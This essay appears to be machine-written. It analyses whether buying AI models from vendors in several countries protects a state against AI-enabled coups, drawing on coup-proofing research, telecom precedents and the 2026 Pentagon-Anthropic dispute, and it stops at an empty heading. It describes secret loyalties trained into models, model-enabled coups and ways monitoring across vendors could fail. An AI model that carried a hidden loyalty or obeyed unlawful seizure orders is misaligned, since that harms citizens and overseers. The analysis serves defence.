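# Spreading AI vendors across countries as protection against capture by one government

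## What does it mean to spread AI vendors across countries, and what should it prevent?

Spreading AI vendors across countries means buying AI models from companies in several countries, so that no one government can give orders to all of them. A vendor is a company that develops AI models and supplies them to others, and the buyer is the government or organisation that depends on those models. Each vendor has a home government, in the country of its headquarters, and may also have host governments, in other countries where it sells its service or keeps staff and servers.

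Some large companies already spread their AI vendors across countries. Executives of Siemens, Renault, the telecoms firm Orange and the French software firm ChapsVision told Reuters in June 2026 that they mix American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider, as Marchandon reported in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026) that Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen from China and Nvidia's Nemotron from the United States, while Renault works with Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral and also uses DeepSeek. These companies want to keep working if a supplier fails them or a government restricts it. A state shares that worry, but it also faces the risk that AI may one day do the work of its army and civil service, and that whoever commands the AI might then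 be able to seize control of the state.

### Why AI could make a coup easier

A person who wants to seize a state by force needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, analysts to find the opponents, and officials to carry out the decrees, and any of them may refuse. The research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this reluctance to obey illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup, because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

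AI that can do these jobs removes those refusals unless someone designs it to refuse. Forethought describes how this might happen without any plot. During a stand-off with a rival power, a military buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Later, the robots receive an illegal order and carry it out. This matters even if only part of the army is automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

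The report's other concerns include secret loyalties and a few executives or officials having far stronger systems than anyone else. A secret loyalty is a hidden goal that someone trains into a model so that it serves one person while appearing to serve the customer. All of this assumes AI that beats top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyber attack. Forethought placed that level far above the systems of April 2025, but noted that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

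One proposed remedy is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. For weapons, Forethought calls this "balance of production". There should be enough suppliers of autonomous military systems that if one subverted its own products, those products would not be enough for a coup. The underlying AI models should also come from different developers, because if five arms makers all build on one developer's model, that developer could subvert all five. Where several developers are of similar strength, a buyer can also use one developer's systems to monitor another's, which it cannot do when a single project is far ahead of the rest.

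Forethought proposes the rule about military suppliers as a defence against secret loyalties. The vendors' nationality hardly matters for that purpose, and two companies in the same country are enough as long as the same person cannot corrupt both. But a head of state may be able to pressure both companies at once, and Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to try.

The report suggests that countries share decisions about AI. They could do this by formal agreement, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, or in practice, by supporting AI development and the supply of computing power in more than one country. Where AI for strategic planning is too disruptive to release to the public, the report suggests that officials of trusted foreign governments could share access with auditors, board members and all the political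 parties. Buying from vendors in several countries applies the same idea to procurement.

### Several vendors under one government

On 2 May 2026 the US Under Secretary of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to run advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*. Having seven vendors seems to protect the Pentagon fairly well against one corrupt executive, although some of them are better known for chips or cloud services than for models. It offers much less protection against the White House, since all seven are American companies under the same president and statutes. Their shared government is what engineers call a single point of failure, one part whose loss brings down the whole system.

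Spreading AI vendors across countries is meant to protect against capture, in which a faction or government gains the power to make a vendor act on its behalf, whether through law, threats, ownership or a change of managers. A faction here is a small political group, in or out of office, that tries to take or keep power unlawfully.

*AI's Political Impact* lists several powers a government can use over AI vendors: export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons; control over access to the home market; designation as a supply-chain risk; procurement rules; and the purchase of shares. The US government used such powers against a US vendor in 2026. In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, as Arab News noted in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government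 'national security' order* (2026). In June, a government order led the company to shut off two of its models for every customer, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Domestic vendors have some means of resisting their government. In its dispute with the government, Anthropic had contractual protections, access to a court and, as Tech Policy Press points out, an injunction. Forethought relies on similar protections, arguing that a government cannot rewrite a vendor's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people may resist the removal of safeguards because they stand to lose from it. Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to act only if an opportunity arises, so even an obstacle they could remove may be enough to stop them.

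These points are fair when applied to a president who tests the limits of the law, but weaker when applied to a faction that has already stopped obeying courts. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to power. A vendor based in another country would at least have its managers there and answer to that country's courts.

### Two separate threats

The case for a foreign vendor therefore starts with the danger that a faction will seize the buyer's own state. A president who loses an election might stay in the palace and tell the interior ministry's AI systems to draw up arrest lists. A vendor whose managers, engineers and servers are all abroad can refuse or switch the service off, and the president's police cannot reach them. Governments have long used a similar method, called counterbalancing, with soldiers. They keep several armed or security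 forces separate so that each can block a coup by another.

A foreign government that controls the buyer's suppliers is a different danger, because it can do harm without anyone in the buyer's country doing anything wrong. The AI could suddenly stop working, or someone could read the buyer's files without the buyer ever finding out. Orange raised the risk of a stoppage in a statement that Euronext carried in June 2026, saying that Europe needs an AI service it can control and that will "never be switched off on a whim". Tech Policy Press argues that foreign armies that buy American AI are worse placed than Anthropic was, because they lack the legal recourse that Anthropic had.

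A purchase that reduces the risk of foreign control can increase the risk of capture by a domestic faction, and vice versa. Suppose a Dutch ministry buys from three companies in California. A Dutch faction would have trouble commanding any of them, but all three are subject to the US government. If the ministry replaces one with a vendor in Amsterdam, the US government has less leverage over the ministry, but the faction has a vendor it could more easily control. Forethought observed in April 2025 that all the frontier developers were in the United States, so an American agency that bought the best models had little to fear from foreign governments but had no supplier outside its own government's reach.

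### What a captor can do with a vendor

A government or faction that has captured a vendor can read the buyer's data, since prompts and documents pass through the vendor's servers and may stay there. The buyer may never find out. It can also cut off the service, which the buyer would notice at once. A foreign government would do this to put pressure on the whole state. A domestic faction would more likely cut off a parliament, a court or a regional government that resists, and keep the service running for itself.

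The captor can also alter the models, by retraining them or changing their instructions, so that they slant their advice or secretly take orders from someone else. Forethought imagines a case where officers all rely on one AI system for strategic advice, and the person who controls it makes every copy simultaneously advise them to support a coup. Finally, the captor can use the models for its own planning, hacking or propaganda without touching the buyer's account.

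More vendors help against some of these powers and hurt against others, as a little arithmetic with invented numbers shows. Say a ministry uses three vendors and sends all its files to each. If all three are in one country, and there is a one-in-ten chance that this country's government captures them together, then a total cut-off and a breach of the files each have a 10% chance. Now put the vendors in three countries, each with its own independent one-in-ten chance of capture:

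- The ministry loses all service only if all three vendors fall, a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.
- One captured vendor is enough for someone to read the files, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, about 27%.
- If the ministry puts each question to all three vendors and goes with the majority, altered models can outvote the honest ones only when at least two vendors have fallen, a chance of 2.8%.

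The ministry could limit what any one captor reads by giving each vendor only part of its files, but then no vendor could fully replace another. The number of contracts makes no difference to the captor's own use of the models, because a faction with sole use of the strongest models gains from them whether or not the ministry is a customer. Protection against that depends on whether anyone beyond the faction's reach has equally good models.

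The figures for three countries also depend on the assumption that no government can reach more than one of the vendors, and having headquarters in different countries is poor evidence of that.

### Where a state can take hold of a vendor

International law lets a state claim jurisdiction on more than one ground. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two. The territorial principle covers conduct on a state's soil or with substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they act, which gives the state extraterritorial reach. A data centre may therefore face claims from the country where it stands, the home country of the company that runs it and the country whose users' data it holds. Whether a state can turn its claim into control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation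 and agreements between states.

For an AI vendor there are at least seven places where a state can take hold.

| Point of control | What it can let a state do |
|---|---|
| Incorporation | Bind the company by law, at home and abroad, and in an emergency replace its directors |
| Parent company | Order the owner, which then instructs the vendor |
| Staff | Question, prosecute or arrest the people who hold the passwords and the know-how |
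| Servers | Seize or switch off machines on its soil, or give orders to the company that runs them elsewhere |
| Chips | Refuse licences for new ones, although installed chips go on running |
| Investors | Vote its own shares, or press the funds under its law to vote theirs |
| Sales | Shut the vendor out of a market or out of government contracts |

Hosting a data centre does not guarantee a country control over it. Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of total investment value, which the researchers used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of value was 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of total value.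 The estimates are rough because they rely on public announcements and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total.

Vendors now sell "sovereign AI" to governments that want such control. In *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, Chang (2026) reports that Stanford researchers examined the offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that these often give the customer control over location and jurisdiction but leave it dependent on American technology it does not control. If an American company also runs the data centre, the customer gains only partial control over jurisdiction. *Sovereign AI* (2025) sets a much stricter standard, which few countries could meet. It requires ownership of data centres and chip fabrication, and control over the interfaces through which users reach a model.

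A hypothetical interior ministry in a mid-sized European country buys from three AI vendors and believes it has spread its risk over three countries. The first vendor has its headquarters in Toronto and serves the ministry from a data centre in the ministry's own capital, but its parent company is in Delaware and half its engineers work in Seattle. The second is a Paris company with no parent. It rents servers in Sweden from an American cloud company, American funds hold a third of its shares, and it earns most of its revenue in the United States. The third is a local firm with local owners, but its product is a thin layer over an American developer's model, which it reaches over the internet. All three depend on American-designed chips.

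The ministry's three suppliers are nominally Canadian, French and domestic. The US government could give orders to the first through its parent company, put pressure on the second through its cloud provider, investors and largest market, and disable the third by cutting off the model it relies on. Some of this leverage is stronger than the rest, since an order to a parent company is close to a direct command, while a minority shareholder can only try to persuade. Still, if the United States wanted to cut the ministry off, three contracts would protect the ministry little more than one.

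The ranking changes if the threat is a faction in the ministry's own capital. The faction could take over the local firm in a morning. It could also seize the Toronto company's servers, which are in the same city, but not its engineers, who are in Seattle. The Paris company has only a contract in the country, so the faction could lose its service but could hardly control the company. The ministry could not tell this from the company's address alone, because a Paris company with forty engineers and a server hall in the ministry's capital would be nearly as exposed as the local firm.

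## When does a vendor in another country make a takeover harder?

Suppose the ministry checks more than the vendors' addresses and finds three vendors in three countries, none of which any outside government can reach. Whether this makes a takeover harder depends on how many of the vendors a faction needs to control. If the ministry's systems act only when all three vendors' models agree, the faction needs all three. If one vendor's models can do the whole job, the faction needs only the easiest target, and having three vendors gives it more targets to choose from.

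### The arithmetic of blocking and acting alone

The same invented one-in-ten chance of capture in each country can be used to work out the chance of a takeover. If all three vendors are in one country, that chance is 0.10, however many of them the takeover needs. If they are in three different countries, it is 0.001 when the takeover needs all three vendors, 0.028 when it needs any two (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 for exactly two, plus 0.001 for all three) and 0.271 when it needs only one. Spreading the vendors across three countries therefore cuts the risk a hundredfold if any one vendor can block the takeover, but nearly triples it if any one can carry it out alone.

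Now suppose that one of the three governments, once captured, has a 0.5 chance of commanding the other two vendors as well, perhaps through their chips or its export law. A faction that needs all three vendors must capture that government anyway, and has a 0.1 chance of doing so. It then gets the other two vendors if the captured government can command them (0.5) or, failing that, if both of their own governments have been captured too (0.5 × 0.01). The total chance is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.005), or 0.0505.

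| Vendors needed for the takeover (illustrative figures) | All in one country | Three countries | Three countries, one with a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0505 |
| Any two | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.0685 |
| Any one | 0.10 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

A takeover that needs all three vendors is fifty times as likely with the lever as without it, though still half as likely as when all three vendors are in one country. Even a lever that works one time in a hundred doubles the risk, from 0.001 to about 0.002, because three separate captures are so unlikely. The lever doesn't change the bottom row, because a faction that can act with one vendor doesn't need the others.

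The choice of countries matters too. Suppose two of the vendors keep their one-in-ten chance of capture, but the third is in a country where the chance is one in two. A takeover that needs any two vendors then has a chance of exactly one in ten, the same as if the ministry had bought everything in one of the safer countries.

The 0.001 figure is too optimistic because real captures would not be fully independent. A war or a financial crisis could weaken several governments at once. But three unrelated factions that each captured a government would still have to cooperate before they could use their vendors together, while a single captor may be able to act alone.

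A vendor that can block an unlawful order can also block a lawful one. If all three vendors must approve every action, any foreign government that captures one of them can halt the ministry, and the chance of at least one capture is 0.271. If any single vendor's approval is enough, a captor needs all three to halt the ministry but only one to misuse it. If two of the three must approve, the chance of a halt and the chance of misuse are both 0.028. A buyer that fears a faction at home and a hostile government abroad about equally should therefore prefer majority approval to unanimity.

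### What gives a vendor the power to block

A second contract does not by itself let anyone block anything. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required that at least two plants be able to make each critical chip, as the blogger prue recalled in *AI in Government* (2025). This reduced the risk that trouble at one plant would stop production, but the second plant could not stop the first plant's chips from going into a missile. Similarly, a ministry with a foreign vendor on standby can carry on if its main vendor fails, but a faction that has captured the main vendor never needs to use the standby.

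A vendor can block a takeover only if orders have to pass through its system before they are carried out. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies how rulers guard against coups, described similar requirements for military forces in a Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020). A force meant to stop a coup must report to the government outside the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power that plotters would seize. A well-armed regiment on a distant border lacks that access, just as a foreign vendor whose models translate documents for the agriculture ministry has no role in carrying out a takeover and so cannot block it.

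Suppose a domestic vendor's models draft arrest warrants, and the police computers accept a warrant only if a foreign vendor's models have checked it and signed it with a cryptographic key, a secret code that the vendor keeps abroad. A faction that controls only the domestic vendor could draft any number of warrants but couldn't issue them. But if the faction can reprogram the police computers to accept warrants without the foreign signature, the foreign vendor can no longer block them. The rule that requires two approvals therefore needs as much protection as the vendors do. A court might hold the only authority to change it, or, in the case of a weapon, the manufacturer might build the rule into the hardware.

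A vendor can block only what people cannot do without its models, and police officers with paper warrants don't need them. A vendor's power to stop a coup is therefore small today, but it would grow as AI replaced officials and soldiers.

The models must also fail independently. prue proposes "ensemble governance", in which officials compare the output of several different models before an important decision. This should catch faults that come from one developer's own choices. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, which the company attributed to training changes that included the use of user ratings. A model from another developer, trained on different signals, would have been a useful check on its advice. But prue points out that the leading models share much of their design and learn from overlapping data, so they may share blind spots. An argument that gets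 one model to treat an illegal order as lawful might then work on the others.

Forethought describes a similar danger in weapons. If one developer's AI designs most of an army's autonomous systems, it may reuse the same software throughout, and a hacker could then compromise most of the machines through a few vulnerabilities. In the model's terms, the common software is a shared lever that the hacker could pull without capturing any government.

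A state could give each vendor its own part of the armed forces instead of asking several vendors to approve each order. This is closer to what Forethought recommends for military suppliers, but even a small part may be enough for a coup. Forethought gives three examples from De Bruin's book: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967, and 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups can win when everyone else stays in barracks out of fear of bloodshed, confusion or inertia. So if a captured vendor runs a tenth of a country's drones, it does not help much if the other vendors' drones only stay out of the coup. They have to be ready to stop it, and someone has to have the authority to send them.

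### What happened when rulers divided their armed forces

De Bruin's research on counterbalancing is the closest large body of evidence on whether this kind of division works. She compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). The data cover each force's supervision, staffing, equipment and deployment, which let her identify the forces that could actually serve as a counterweight to the army. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and fell, while many earlier studies had looked mainly at those who survived.

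She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. That is a considerable benefit, since nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Military strength does not seem to explain the result, because she found it only weakly related to both counterbalancing and the success of coups.

De Bruin examined twelve failed and four successful coup attempts to find out why counterbalancing works. One possible reason is that the commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters struggle to coordinate them. Another is that a presidential guard or militia has a reason to resist a coup because it expects the new rulers to disband it. According to The Strategy Bridge, such resistance was much more prominent in the cases than coordination problems.

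But counterbalancing does not seem to discourage soldiers from attempting coups. De Bruin found that creating a new counterweight raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, which she attributes to the regular army's resentment of the new force. The kind of force appears to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk of an attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

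If the effect is real, it could cancel the benefit. To use invented numbers again, suppose a new force cuts a coup's chance of success from one half to one third but makes attempts 50% more common. The ruler is then as likely to lose power to a coup as before.

The third finding is that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but the risk rises when there is an armed counterweight, because there is then somebody to fight. De Bruin contrasts two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into civil war.

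Other researchers disagree about how much counterbalancing achieves. Jin describes the findings as inconsistent in *Coup-proofing* (2024). Powell found in 2012 that the number of ground combat forces had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their success, but that paramilitary forces reduced both. Böhmelt and Pilster found in 2015 that dividing the military makes coups less likely only up to the point of two equally strong forces, after which further division makes them more likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated measures gave rulers more time but left the general risk of a coup high. In his review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he considered this consistent with her findings.

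A government that spreads its AI vendors across countries should probably expect a similar result, with takeovers less likely to succeed but attempted no less often. The period just before a foreign vendor's system starts work might be especially dangerous, because a faction that already controls the domestic vendor would know it was about to lose its opportunity. This is a reason to bring in the foreign vendor early, before anyone relies on commanding the whole system. Böhmelt and Pilster's result also gives some reason to doubt that five vendors are better than two or three.

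### Rulers who relied on foreign soldiers

Some rulers have gone further and recruited foreigners into their armed forces. *The dictator's legionnaires* (Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, 2023) compares autocracies that did this between 1946 and 2010 with those that did not. It counts only open recruitment policies that lasted at least six months and brought in at least 100 people, and it excludes policies aimed solely at foreigners of the country's own ethnic group.

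Coup attempts occurred in 6.2% of the 4,162 country-years in the sample (a country-year is one country observed for one year). The probability of an attempt was 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points lower in regimes with foreign recruits, a difference of more than half the average risk. In some additional tests, the results were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Rulers also chose whether to recruit foreigners, so some other difference between these regimes might explain part of the gap. Still, the finding suggests that foreigners deter coup attempts, an effect De Bruin did not find for counterweights in general.

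Mehrl and Escribà-Folch argue that foreign recruits are loyal because they depend on the ruler for their pay and position, have no following in local politics, and could persuade few local soldiers to join a coup. In Uganda, Idi Amin came to depend on recruits from Sudan and Zaire. Discontented officers rebelled in 1974 and captured the capital, but a guard under a Zairean commander and a regiment under a Sudanese one were crucial in defeating them.

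The same isolation makes foreign soldiers more willing to fire on the public. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch found that mass uprisings, which began in 3.6% of country-years, were about 2.7 percentage points less likely where foreigners served. They attribute this to protesters' fear of violent repression. In Bahrain in 2011, security forces recruited mostly from Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan led the crackdown on demonstrators. Rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands were also the most likely to start recruiting abroad.

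This is discouraging for a state that wants to protect its constitution. Foreign guards protected whoever paid them, including Amin, who had himself taken power in a coup. A foreign AI vendor might also serve whoever pays it if its only contact is the president's office. Its engineers would have no friends or relatives among the protesters, and they might know too little about the country's politics to recognise an unlawful order.

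Foreign troops who remain under their own government's command are perhaps a better comparison for a vendor whose managers stay in their home country. Allen, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *US Military Deployments and the Risk of Coup d'État*, analysed coups from 1951 to 2019 and found that the presence of US troops makes a coup in the host country less likely. They argue that the troops support the host government and its security forces, and reduce what plotters could gain from a successful coup.

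A foreign patron's help does not always have this effect, though. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), which covers dictatorships that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010, found no association between sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain and a regime's survival. Soviet sponsorship did reduce the risk of collapse, which the article attributes to Moscow imposing effective measures against coups on its clients when the Western powers did not. *Training the Man on Horseback*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that US training can even lead to more coup attempts, and more successful ones, because it strengthens the army in states where few civilian institutions balance it.

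Whether a foreign vendor makes a takeover harder depends a good deal on what it does. A vendor that has to approve the interior ministry's orders is a check on the ministry, but one that sells the ministry a powerful model and trains its staff to run the model alone strengthens both the ministry and any faction that takes it over.

### Where the comparison with soldiers breaks down

The takeovers in De Bruin's cases failed largely because guards and militias feared for their future under the new rulers. An AI vendor may have no such fear. The new regime could renew its contract or offer it a bigger one, and it would lose a customer by refusing. A foreign vendor may have other reasons to refuse, such as the law of its home country, its reputation or the objections of its staff, but the military evidence gives little indication of how strong those reasons are.

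A vendor also has fewer ways to resist than a presidential guard, which can retake a television station. Unless its models already control armed machines, a vendor can only refuse an order or switch off its service. The refusal may not matter if the faction has enough soldiers, or enough models from another source.

Plotters have to win over a battalion officer by officer, and they risk being reported each time. But someone who controls a vendor can change every copy of its model by retraining it once, and the buyer may not notice. This makes it more dangerous to rely on a vendor's loyalty than on a battalion's, and more useful to compare vendors' models regularly than to compare regiments.

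The risks of counterbalancing may also be different for AI vendors. A second vendor might provoke less of a backlash than a new militia because software does not resent a rival, although the generals and officials who lose control could still react badly. Civil war could be a greater danger. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch note that officers often decide which side to join out of a shared wish to avoid bloodshed within the army. Two drone fleets running on different vendors' models would not show this restraint unless their developers had trained them to hold back, so they might fight where two regiments would have negotiated.

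The most serious difference is who is trying to take power. De Bruin says her book is about traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes illegal powers. She wrote in 2021 that Donald Trump's efforts to remain in power had shown her some of the limits of that scope, and that if she were starting again she might say more about how her research applies to other cases. Rulers build counterweights such as a presidential guard to protect themselves, so in a self-coup the guard is on the plotter's side.

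The same would be true of a foreign vendor that takes its orders from the president. To protect a country against its own head of state, someone else would need the power to approve or refuse. For example, a parliament or supreme court could hold the contract, and the vendor would have to follow that body's instructions even if the president's office paid the bill.

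## Could a faction in power coerce the foreign vendor or replace it?

A faction that controls the government can force a foreign vendor to obey or get rid of it, even if parliament holds the contract and the president therefore cannot end it alone. The faction would control the vendor's licences, the rules for its industry and the police where its local staff live.

### From cancellation to forced sale

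The simplest option is to cancel the contract. Many governments reserve the right to end a contract at any time, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. This gets rid of the vendor's refusals, but the government also loses the vendor's models, so it suits a faction that already has another supplier. Cancelling doesn't stop a court, a province or an opposition party from using the vendor.

The government can also reach those other users by banning the vendor on security grounds. If it declares the vendor a danger to the state, every agency and contractor has to drop it. The faction can then give the public a reason for the ban that is unrelated to its plans.

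A faction that wants to control the vendor's models might threaten the vendor's local staff. A local sales manager probably can't retrain a model herself, but her employer abroad may retrain it as the faction demands to keep her out of prison.

The faction could also seize the vendor's local servers. If those servers hold the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) in readable form, the faction can run the model without the vendor and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the servers only pass questions on to a data centre abroad, the faction gets some hardware and perhaps a record of past questions.

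Finally, the faction can force the vendor to sell its local company to a friendly owner. The new owner gets the staff, licences and customer records, but not the laboratory that develops the next model. The vendor's home government may also forbid the technology's sale. China put recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020, which gave it a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok's American business with the algorithm included.

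### How foreign firms responded to pressure

AI vendors are too new to have much of a record, so the nearest precedents come from phone networks and app stores.

In January 2011 the British company Vodafone owned a little over half of Vodafone Egypt, and the state-controlled Telecom Egypt owned most of the rest. On 28 January, the fourth day of mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the authorities ordered all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone obeyed the same day. The company said Egyptian law entitled the government to give the order, that it had no legal or practical alternative, and that it had to consider its employees' safety. Calls resumed the next day and internet access on 2 February.

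The authorities also used emergency powers to send text messages over the operators' networks. One message urged loyal men to confront traitors and criminals, and another gave the location of a pro-Mubarak rally. On 3 February Vodafone's head office in England publicly protested that this was unacceptable and that the messages should identify their real sender. The protest made public who was behind the messages, but having a head office abroad changed little else, because the masts, switches and technicians were all in Egypt, where the authorities could have shut down the network themselves.

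Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power on 1 February 2021. Within a week the junta ordered operators to block Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram, and then to cut off mobile internet. Telenor complied under protest. It published the orders it received until 14 February, when it said it could no longer do so. The junta also wanted operators to switch on equipment for listening to calls and reading messages in real time. Telenor refused, saying this would conflict with Norwegian and European sanctions.

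Reuters reported that the authorities had told senior telecoms executives, including foreigners, not to leave the country without permission. In July Telenor agreed to sell the business to M1 Group of Lebanon for $105 million. The junta approved the sale only in March 2022, after M1 brought in a local majority partner with ties to the military.

Telenor's foreign headquarters made a difference for about a year because the company could cite Norwegian law as a reason to refuse, which a local firm could hardly have done. But when Telenor left, the network and its customers' call records went to owners the junta had approved. An AI vendor that runs its models abroad could leave less behind, since it can cut off access from there. It would still need to have kept the buyer's records out of the country or deleted them in time.

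The third case took place in Russia. Smart Voting, an app made by the team of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny, told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A Russian court had banned Navalny's organisations as extremist, and the communications regulator demanded that Apple and Google remove the app from their stores. The companies held out for several weeks, then removed it in Russia on 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in the parliamentary election.

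The Washington Post reported the following year that security agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents came to her room. Only the companies' headquarters in California could remove the app, and they could have refused, but they gave in because of a threat to an employee in Moscow.

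Distance still limited what Russia gained. The government had one app removed but did not gain control of the stores, and the app stayed available in other countries. In 2022 the authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which then went bankrupt. Google moved employees abroad, and Russians could still use its search engine and YouTube. By then Russia had passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open offices in the country, which critics saw as a way to obtain hostages.

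The pressure in all three countries depended on people or equipment the government could reach. An AI vendor could try to keep both abroad, though an interior ministry would probably want nearby engineers with local security clearances. The orders were also easy to carry out, since Vodafone had to switch something off and Apple and Google had to take down an app. Retraining a model to help with unlawful arrests would involve more people at headquarters, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

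Three cases are too few to show how often such pressure works, and these three are well known partly because the companies gave in or left. A company that quietly refused and suffered no consequences would attract less attention.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of a government excluding an AI vendor comes from the United States in 2026, when the Pentagon acted against an American supplier that refused its terms. Nobody was seizing the state in that case, but a faction might do the same.

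US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

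On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to the country and designate it a supply-chain risk. Or he might treat it as essential and compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. He also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

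Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all other business.

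The disputed restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon was already running. If officials had broken the contract, Claude would have kept answering them unless its training led it to refuse. The case is therefore better evidence of how a government treats a vendor that refuses than of whether the vendor's refusal can stop anything.

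### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which both let it exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, among other risks |
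| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes: it is aimed at covert sabotage | No: the vendor's motive does not matter |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation set aside, with appeals likely | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending |

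Under section 3252 the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this finding to committees of Congress. Judge Lin, who heard the case in California, found that Hegseth had asserted that no such measure was available, with no sign that he had considered alternatives. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

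The D.C. Circuit did not dispute her reading of section 3252, but it read the 2018 law more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic could deny the Pentagon functions it needs, because the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

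On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress had other threats in mind when it passed the law. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

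Defending the government's position, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful military uses. A foreign vendor that could block a ministry's orders would create this uncertainty by design. Even a government with no unlawful plans could reasonably object to that, so a faction's objection would sound reasonable too.

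### Who replaced Anthropic

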